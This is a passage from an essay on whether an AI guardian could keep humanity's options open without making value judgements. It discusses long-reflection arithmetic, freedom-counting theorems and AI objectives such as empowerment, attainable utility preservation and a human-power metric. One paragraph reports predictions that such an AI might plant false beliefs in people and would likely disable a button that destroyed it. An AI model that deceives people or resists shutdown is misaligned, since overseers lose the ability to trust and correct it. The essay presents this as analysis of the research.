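Waiting: 0.9 × [*q* × 100 + (1 − *q*) × 50] = 45 + 45*q*

Waiting is better if *q* is greater than one-ninth, so even a one-in-eight chance that reflection would succeed is enough to justify waiting. This is a strong argument for patience, and the guardian can follow it without knowing which view is true.

The guardian still needs the 100 and the 0, which come from the two theories of value. If the choice were between a universe of happiness machines and a universe of people who work, learn and love each other, a hedonist and a critic of hedonism might both accept figures close to these. But suppose the wrong choice would still be worth 80. Choosing now would then be worth 90, and waiting would be worth 81 + 9*q*, which is never more than 90. To tell whether the choice is worth postponing, the guardian has to know roughly how bad the best future under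 each theory would be under the other.

The result also changes if one view has far more at stake. Suppose the right choice is worth 1,000 if the first view is true but 100 if the second is, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. Someone who had to choose now would follow the first view.

Choosing now: 0.5 × 1,000 = 500

Waiting: 0.9 × [*q* × 550 + (1 − *q*) × 500] = 450 + 45*q*

Waiting is now worth at most 495, so the guardian should let people act on the first view immediately, even if reflection were certain to reveal the truth. With a waiting cost of 10 per cent, acting immediately is better whenever one view has more than nine times as much at stake as the other. A total utilitarian who hopes to fill billions of galaxies could easily claim to have more than nine times as much at stake as someone who wants to preserve village life.

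The guardian's makers could, for example, put every view's scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so that no view wins just because it uses large numbers. But without an agreed way to compare theories, they would be choosing that scale themselves.

### The price of delay

The 10 per cent loss from waiting also needs a justification. Part of the loss comes from the risk that a catastrophe will happen before people have made up their minds. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's example of a world that has reduced existential risk to 1 per cent per century. The chance of surviving ten such centuries is about 90 per cent, so the loss in the worked example roughly matches the risk of spending a thousand years on reflection in that world.

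Reflecting for 10,000 years would be much harder to justify. Humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving that long, so waiting would be worth no more than 37 even if reflection always succeeded, compared with 50 for choosing now. This assumes that choosing now would end the danger, perhaps because people would spread to so many planets that no single disaster could reach them all.

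A reliable guardian could make waiting much safer, which would make a long reflection much more reasonable. Ord calculates that if the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent and so on, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

But delay can do harm even if it doesn't lead to catastrophe, and moral views differ on how much. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief", because a civilization would take billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually use. A total utilitarian could therefore accept a thousand years of reflection as losing almost nothing. A woman of seventy, however, might be able to live for many centuries if she were allowed to alter her biology. On a person-affecting view, making her wait thirty years might deprive her of nearly everything she had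 to gain. The guardian can't work out how much harm waiting does until somebody tells it how much her loss matters.

### Waiting closes options too

Some options disappear if nobody acts. A language with three hundred elderly speakers will die out during a long reflection unless somebody teaches it to children. If a religious group that wants to found a society on another planet has to wait two centuries, its descendants may no longer care. The guardian would have to interfere in what parents teach their children if it protected every language and every wish to emigrate, and if it protected only some, it would have to decide which ones mattered.

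People may also have to make irreversible choices before the reflection can safely begin. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the objection that nearly eliminating existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and cognitive enhancement. The reflection was supposed to inform these decisions, including whether to build the guardian. Bostrom warns that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone could, without adequate safeguards, lead to permanent stagnation or a repressive regime.

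Letting people do as they like in space could close off more options than restricting them would. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured a large part of it could outgrow all the others without fighting a war. The essay suggests delaying the large-scale use of space, for instance by making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Some restrictions could start when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

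A guardian could enforce a delay like this, which would probably keep more futures possible than a race would. But would-be settlers who grew old on Earth during the delay would permanently lose their option. The guardian would be making a value judgement, which most people might share, that this loss matters less than the futures it kept open for everyone else.

Ord proposes minimizing lock-in as a guiding principle. Some options, such as deliberate extinction, would close off all the others, so one might conclude that this principle is the only thing to lock in. Ord prefers softer measures, such as delaying the dangerous options or requiring a very large majority to approve them, as many constitutions do for amendments.

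The same principle would replace a permanent ban on slavery with one that was extremely hard to repeal. Someone who is certain that slavery is wrong will see no benefit in making repeal possible at all. Keeping an option open is valuable only if there is a real chance that people will be right to take it, and hardly anyone thinks this about slavery. So somebody has to tell the guardian which questions are open before it can protect them.

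### Learning or corruption

Applying Bostrom's condition that humanity's values should escape corruption requires a value judgment. Suppose that after three hundred years of reflection, nearly everyone wants the compulsory religion, which would have horrified their ancestors. The guardian has to decide whether people have learned something or their values have been corrupted.

The AI can't simply trust whatever people believe at the end of the reflection, because then no change could count as corruption. It also can't compare their conclusion with the right answer, because the reflection was meant to find that answer. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about the long reflection, similarly argues that without at least some moral knowledge to start with, people can observe "moral motion" but can't tell whether it is moral progress.

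The natural solution is to look at how people changed their minds. If someone put a drug in the water supply that made everyone devout, the guardian could call the change corruption without judging the religion. It could do the same for conversions caused by torture, threats or forged evidence. This would deal with many of the worst cases, and much of the work would be checking facts.

Other influences are harder to classify. A man might convert after his daughter's death, or because an AI companion he has talked to every evening for ten years gently encouraged him. The greater intelligence Bostrom wants is another hard case, because engineered minds might come to value different things. Kass fears that altered people would forget what they had lost, so he might see this as the corruption to avoid. A transhumanist might reply that it was the unaltered whose judgement was unreliable, since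 they had accepted death only because they couldn't escape it. The guardian can't tell which change of mind to respect from how it came about alone, because the two sides disagree about whether that process improves judgement.

### Rules for a reflection

A reflection also needs rules about who takes part. *Reading List Preview* asks who "we" are when Ord says that we will reflect on what we truly desire. Most people had no part in the Renaissance, and a long reflection might likewise consist of people who enjoy long discussions. These people might come to think that others disagree only because they haven't reflected enough, and so lose sympathy with them. Animals can't take part, and digital minds might be able to copy themselves until they outnumbered everyone else.

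The rules would also have to define what counts as a good reason. Suppose a woman believes that people learn moral truths mainly through prayer. A process that considers only arguments and scientific evidence rules out her view from the start. But if the process gives her revelations the same weight as evidence, many philosophers will refuse to take part. MacAskill's condition that better arguments should win has the same problem, because people disagree about which arguments are better.

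In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) raises the more practical questions of whether a reflection could last 10,000 years without harming people, and whether moral philosophy can make progress when it is cut off from the situations in which people actually live. If people need to try different ways of living to learn which are worthwhile, the guardian will have to permit experiments, and some of these, such as a colony of altered humans, may be hard to reverse.

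An AI told to keep options open must also judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. AI developers already have to use this concept. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its AI model should behave, counts a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's or by a group of people, even Anthropic's own employees, using AI to seize power "illegitimately and non-collaboratively". An army surrounding a parliament is clearly illegitimate, but it is much harder to judge a party that wins every election for two hundred years because its AI writes the most persuasive speeches.

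### Fewer judgements, and easier to reverse

A defender of this approach can accept most of these points and still think it is a great improvement. A judge who excludes a bribed witness needs an opinion about bribery, but not about whether the defendant is guilty. Similarly, a guardian that forbids threats and forged evidence needs some standards for how people should inquire, but it can leave open whether they should settle the stars or stay at home. It would make far fewer value judgements than a guardian that had to decide how good each future was.

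Its mistakes might also be easier to correct. If the rules of the reflection unfairly excluded somebody in its twentieth year, people could include them in the fortieth. Forethought recommends explicitly temporary commitments for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AIs should have. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

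A guardian that keeps options open may not need a complete ranking of futures, but its judgements can still do harm. A rule that is easy to repeal on paper can still shape the people who would have to repeal it. If ten generations grew up with a process that gave prayer no weight, few people at the next review might want to change it. The guardian could make sure that dissenting communities survived, but it would have to decide which ones to protect and how much to help them.

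The makers could combine this approach with the short list of shared goods by treating survival, freedom from torture and the ban on slavery as settled, and telling the guardian to keep other questions open. That would deal with the compulsory religion better than either approach alone, because the guardian would stop the machines from enforcing it for ever and would protect people from torture and slavery in the meantime.

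The guardian would have more trouble with the small, contented Earth. It would stop people from binding their descendants to stay there, but it would have no reason to intervene if each generation freely decided to stay for another twenty years. People could keep doing this for a billion years, until the Earth was no longer habitable. A total utilitarian would say that almost all of humanity's potential had been lost, though nobody had made an irreversible choice for the guardian to block.

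## Whether options can be counted without valuing them

An AI guardian that keeps options open has to know whether people have more or fewer of them. If it could tell by counting alone, it could do its job without ranking any futures. Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI risk, reportedly once suggested defining existential risk as a reduction in the number of options available. The person who reported this, in an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, thought the idea was doomed. They expected that anyone who tried to define "options" objectively would end up measuring something physical that nobody cares about, such as how many particles people have and how many ways there are to arrange them.

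### Why counting is hard to avoid

Economists have studied the same problem on a smaller scale, by asking which of two sets of options gives a person more freedom. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three plausible assumptions has to answer by counting:

- All sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
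- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one they share, never changes how the sets compare.

The proof starts with four options, a, b, c and d. A set containing only a offers the same freedom as a set containing only c, so adding b to both means that {a, b} offers the same freedom as {b, c}. Likewise, a set containing only b offers the same freedom as one containing only d, so adding c to both means that {b, c} offers the same freedom as {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} offer the same freedom, although they have no options in common. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size offer the same freedom. Because two options offer more freedom than one, a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one, whatever the options are. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this way of judging freedom "naive".

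Suppose the guardian can keep only one of two sets of futures open. One set contains fifty futures in which the same dictatorship rules for ever and only its flag differs. The other contains three: people settle other stars, they remain a small, contented population on Earth, or they split up into thousands of independent cities that each try a different way of life. If the guardian chose by counting futures, it would keep the first set.

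The free societies would have flags too. If each could choose among the same fifty, they would have 150 futures between them, and counting would favour them. But the guardian can't start counting until it knows which differences make two futures distinct. If flags count, so might the dictator's uniforms and the position of every grain of sand. Counting every physical difference would at least treat all futures alike. But as Dewey's critic predicted, the guardian would then have to prefer a dictatorship that had conquered a thousand galaxies to a free society on one planet, because the dictatorship could arrange matter in vastly more ways.

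To count only the important differences between options, the guardian has to judge which differences matter. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) mentions work that looks at how dissimilar options are instead of how many there are. But a measure of dissimilarity has to give each kind of difference a weight, and the guardian would need the same judgement to give more weight to whether people can vote than to the colour of their flag.

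Foster traces Pattanaik and Xu's result mainly to the assumption that all single-option sets are equal. He weakened the other assumptions to allow that a second option might add nothing, and that adding the same option to two unequal sets might make them equal. The only rankings left were simple counting, counting up to some maximum, and treating all sets as equal. He thinks the result is hard to fault if one can't tell the options apart in any way that matters. But people know a great deal about how dictatorships differ from free societies.

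Two sets of options can be compared without valuing them when one contains every option in the other and some more, since the larger set offers at least as much choice. But a guardian would hardly ever face such a comparison. If it stops a coup, it rules out the futures in which the coup succeeds, and if it stands aside, it rules out the futures in which it steps in, so neither set of remaining futures contains the other. The guardian also can't just check which futures remain possible, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves gives the same reason against defining potential by the best possible future.

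### Options that somebody might want

The economist Amartya Sen rejects the assumption that all sets containing a single option offer equal freedom. He imagines wanting to walk home from the office. In one case he is allowed only to walk, and in the other only to hop on one leg. He has one option either way, but he finds it absurd to say that he is equally free. Someone who can already walk also wouldn't become much freer by being allowed to hop. For Sen, the freedom that matters is the freedom to do and be things that people value and have reason to value. An AI that followed his view would need a way to identify those things.

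In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter argues that having more freedom is valuable apart from the value of the particular things it allows a person to do. One reason is that people don't know which of their options will turn out to matter, just as someone going abroad may take more money than they have plans for because they don't know what they will need. This gives a guardian a reason to protect options that nobody currently wants. The guardian still has to measure those options, though, and Carter distinguishes possible actions by where and when they would take place. This avoids judging the actions, but it brings back the problem of the dictatorship with a thousand galaxies.

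Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, offers a better way to deal with the fifty flags. He considers a person who never minds having extra options and sometimes prefers two sets combined to either one alone. Given one further consistency condition, he proves that this person chooses between sets as if "uncertain about future tastes". The value of a set is then:

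Value = sum over possible tastes of (probability of the taste × value of the best option by that taste)

If people might come to want either to settle the stars or to stay on Earth, keeping both options open is worth more than keeping only one. A third option that nobody would ever choose adds no value. If nobody is likely to care about flags, having fifty possible dictatorships to choose from that differ only in their flags is worth the same as having one.

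To use this formula, the guardian needs a list of the tastes people might have, the probability of each, and how much is at stake under each. If its makers list fifty tastes, each a passion for a different flag, the fifty dictatorships count separately again. The guardian also can't work out the probabilities and stakes just by observing which options people like to keep open. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard versions of this theory can't separate people's tastes from their beliefs about which tastes they will have. For example, a 50 per cent chance of gaining 100 from an option and a 10 per cent chance of gaining 500 both add an expected 50, so they lead to the same choices.

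### Influence without goals

Researchers who design AI agents have tried to measure options in ways that a machine can calculate. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure they named empowerment, which doesn't mention goals or tastes:

Empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is the state of the world that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits that learning one reveals about the other. If eight buttons each reliably light a different lamp, a person with access to them has three bits of empowerment, because 2³ is 8. If all eight light the same lamp, or light lamps at random, the person has none. Empowerment improves on simple counting because it doesn't count duplicate options separately or include options that don't work.

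*Active Inference* (2026) borrows an example from Polani to show that empowerment, in its usual form, leaves out what the agent wants. A footballer with the ball has a lot of potential empowerment because the ball could be kicked in many directions. In front of an open goal, though, a player who wants to score has only one sensible option. The usual measure still includes all the directions in which no player would ever want to kick the ball.

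Counting options without valuing them can go badly wrong. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an AI assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment may give them wide influence over things irrelevant to every goal they might have, instead of the means to achieve all those goals. For example, a panel of twenty switches that each turn a coloured light on or off can produce about a million patterns, so it gives a person 20 bits of empowerment. A panel of four buttons that bring food, medicine, heat or a doctor gives only two bits. An assistant choosing between these panels would therefore give the lights to someone who was starving.

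The same paper shows that people who can reliably achieve many different goals must have some empowerment, but people with a lot of empowerment may be unable to achieve any of their goals. In simulations of simple random environments, measures of empowerment and of the ability to achieve goals were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they study would be a safe objective for an AI. Their result is a problem for a guardian that is supposed to avoid values, because a measure of influence becomes much more useful once somebody adds a list of goals.

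Even if an AI's makers don't specify any goals, they have to decide whose empowerment counts. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated floor plans with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move the boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over what happened next, but its objective didn't include the bystander's influence. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated floor plans, depending on the conditions. An AI guarding everyone would have no human bystanders, but it would still have to trade one person's influence against another's when only one of them could use a doorway.

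### Keeping random goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation takes a different approach. It gives an AI an ordinary task and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). In plain notation:

Adjusted reward = reward for the task − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Penalty = sum over the other goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

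Q measures how well the AI could achieve one of the other goals after acting or after doing nothing. The scale makes the result independent of Q's units, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

The other goals need not be good ones. In simple simulated worlds, the AI avoided side effects even when the researchers generated the goals at random. In the more complicated worlds of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a single random goal was enough for the AI to avoid many of them. This is probably because the same events interfere with very different goals. A robot that smashes its equipment, for example, will be worse at almost everything. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) emphasizes that the designers got this result without specifying what counted as a side effect. This is the best experimental support for the hope that an AI could protect what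 people care about without knowing what it is.

But *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the method protects the AI's own ability to pursue goals, not other people's. A household robot and its owner are hindered by many of the same things, such as a broken machine or a blocked door. A superintelligent guardian, though, might be able to do nearly everything after human extinction that it could do before, so protecting its abilities might not protect humanity's. The makers could measure people's abilities instead, but then they would have to decide which people and which abilities to include.

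The comparison with doing nothing also matters more for a guardian than for a household robot. If doing nothing would let a plague kill everyone, the guardian incurs no penalty for doing nothing, but it may incur one for stopping the plague. Suppose it could achieve three other goals to levels of 10, 10 and 10 if it did nothing, and 10, 4 and 13 if it destroyed an extortionist's laboratory. The penalty for destroying the laboratory is 0 + 6 + 3 = 9, since gains count as well as losses. Dividing this by a scale of 30 and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of 0.3λ. If destroying the laboratory is worth 0.2, the guardian does it when λ is 0.5 and does nothing when λ is 1.

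Somebody has to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says the original method's main limitations include the lack of a principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. Even if there were one, the makers would first have to choose the target. For a guardian, that means deciding how much disruption is acceptable to prevent a given amount of harm.

### How many goals people can reach

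The measure closest to what a guardian would need comes from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They want an AI to increase people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without ever guessing which goals people actually have. For each person, the AI calculates:

X = sum over possible goals of (probability of achieving the goal if the person pursued it)^ζ

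Power = log₂ X

X is roughly the number of goals that the person can choose to achieve, and ζ controls how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has an X of 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, has an X of 4 × ¼ = 1, or no power. The AI then gives the world a score at each moment:

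Score = −(sum over people of 1 ÷ X^ξ)^η

A higher ξ gives more protection to people with little power, and η discourages the AI from giving people a lot of power at one time and very little at another. The AI tries to keep this score high over the long run but does not maximize it, in case the score leaves something out.

Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small simulated world where a locked door separated a human from the place they wanted to reach. The AI didn't know where that was, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the human's way, though nobody had rewarded it for helping with the door. A guardian that could help humanity like this, without needing to know what people wanted, would be very attractive.

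Nobody has a list of goals for human life as convenient as the squares on a floor. Heitzig and Potham's revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives much of the formula from explicit assumptions. One is neutrality, which means that a person's power can depend only on the number of goals and how achievable they are. Being able to get a haircut then counts as much as being able to marry, and the result depends on how finely the makers divide up the goals. If a student can become either a teacher or an engineer, she has one bit of power. If the makers replace "teacher" with seven goals, one for each subject she could teach, she can achieve eight goals and has three bits, though nothing in her life has changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals and the level of detail in the AI's model of the world could both go wrong.

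They also describe several of the numbers in their formulas as normative parameters, and much can depend on the value of one of them, ξ. In 2025 they set it to 1 so that no gain to one other person could justify taking away someone's last choice between two things. If two people each have an X of 2, the sum of 1/X is ½ + ½ = 1. If one drops to 1, the sum stays above 1 however powerful the other becomes, so the score is worse. But if three people each have an X of 2, the sum is 1.5. Reducing one of them to 1 and raising the other two to 5 lowers it to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which the AI would count as an improvement.

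A general result in the 2026 paper implies that, in a world of eight billion people with two options each, ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against any gains to everybody else. At that level, the guardian would ignore almost everyone except the people with the fewest options. Egalitarians and libertarians would choose very different values of ξ, and no fact about the world would show which was right.

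How much to discount the future is another choice. The experiment gave each step 0.99 times the weight of the one before. If a step were a year, people's power a thousand years from now would matter about 23,000 times less than their power today. An AI protecting humanity's long-term potential would need a discount factor much closer to 1.

The formula also needs a list of people. If the guardian updated the list as people were born and died, each birth would lower the score by adding to the sum. An empty world would score 0, the highest possible score. Heitzig and Potham don't propose using the formula this way, and they expect problems with population ethics and with who counts as human. The makers could avoid the worst result by keeping the dead on the list as people with almost no power. They would still have to decide whether to include people who might never be born, which is one of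 the main disagreements between total utilitarianism and person-affecting views.

Some behaviour that Heitzig and Potham predict would also surprise people who expected a neutral servant. The AI would limit how many options it offered, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. If the truth about how others would behave made people's goals harder to achieve, it might give them false beliefs about it. It would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would end its help for good. Heitzig and Potham note that the AI would do these things only when doing so increased people's total measured power. They leave open whether the behaviour is undesirable, but somebody who values honesty for its own sake would say that the deception is.

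### Options a guardian must close

Someone who learns to make a virus that could kill everyone gains an option, so by simple counting they are freer. Kreps's formula doesn't count the new option against them either, because a person who doesn't want to use it can choose something else. This is reasonable for one person in full control of their choices. Foster mentions the economist Walter Bossert's objection that counting assumes there is no chance at all of anyone carrying out a bad option unintentionally. A guardian also has to deal with other people, who will choose differently. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of releasing the virus in a given year, the chance that nobody released it that year would be about one in 3,000.

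One natural rule is to close an option if leaving it open would give people less choice overall. This sounds descriptive, and it deals well with the virus, which adds one option for its maker and could remove everyone's options. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to behave in much this way without a list of forbidden weapons. They expect it to give people the means to harm themselves only if it judged that they would most probably not do so, and to be even more reluctant to give them the means to harm others. With a high enough ξ, the same rule would also forbid slavery, however many options slavery gave the owners.

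The rule is harder to apply to a machine that people could keep at home to make either medicines or viruses. Banning it would take away both. The guardian would have to compare the loss of the medicines with the risk of extinction, and its answer would depend on how many goals its makers had listed under health, how they had set ξ, and how much they discounted the future. The makers could replace this comparison with a fixed rule, such as closing any option that lets one person kill more than a million others. The guardian could apply that rule by forecasting deaths, and nearly every moral view would support it, but the makers would already have judged that preventing those deaths was worth the loss of the medicines.

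Some terrible options don't reduce anyone's choices. If a man tortures a dog in private, no human has fewer options than before. The same is true if he creates a thousand conscious programs that can only suffer, unless the guardian's makers have counted programs as people. A guardian that closed options only to preserve human choice would not stop him.

The rule would also close some options that people have good reasons to use. A gambler may ask every casino to ban him for life, and a nun may take permanent vows. Both give up choices and may live better as a result. The makers could exempt decisions that restrict only the person who makes them. But if everyone alive separately chose to be sterilized, humanity would end even though each person had restricted only themselves. To decide whether the exemption applied, the guardian would need to know whether people who might never exist had any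 options to lose.
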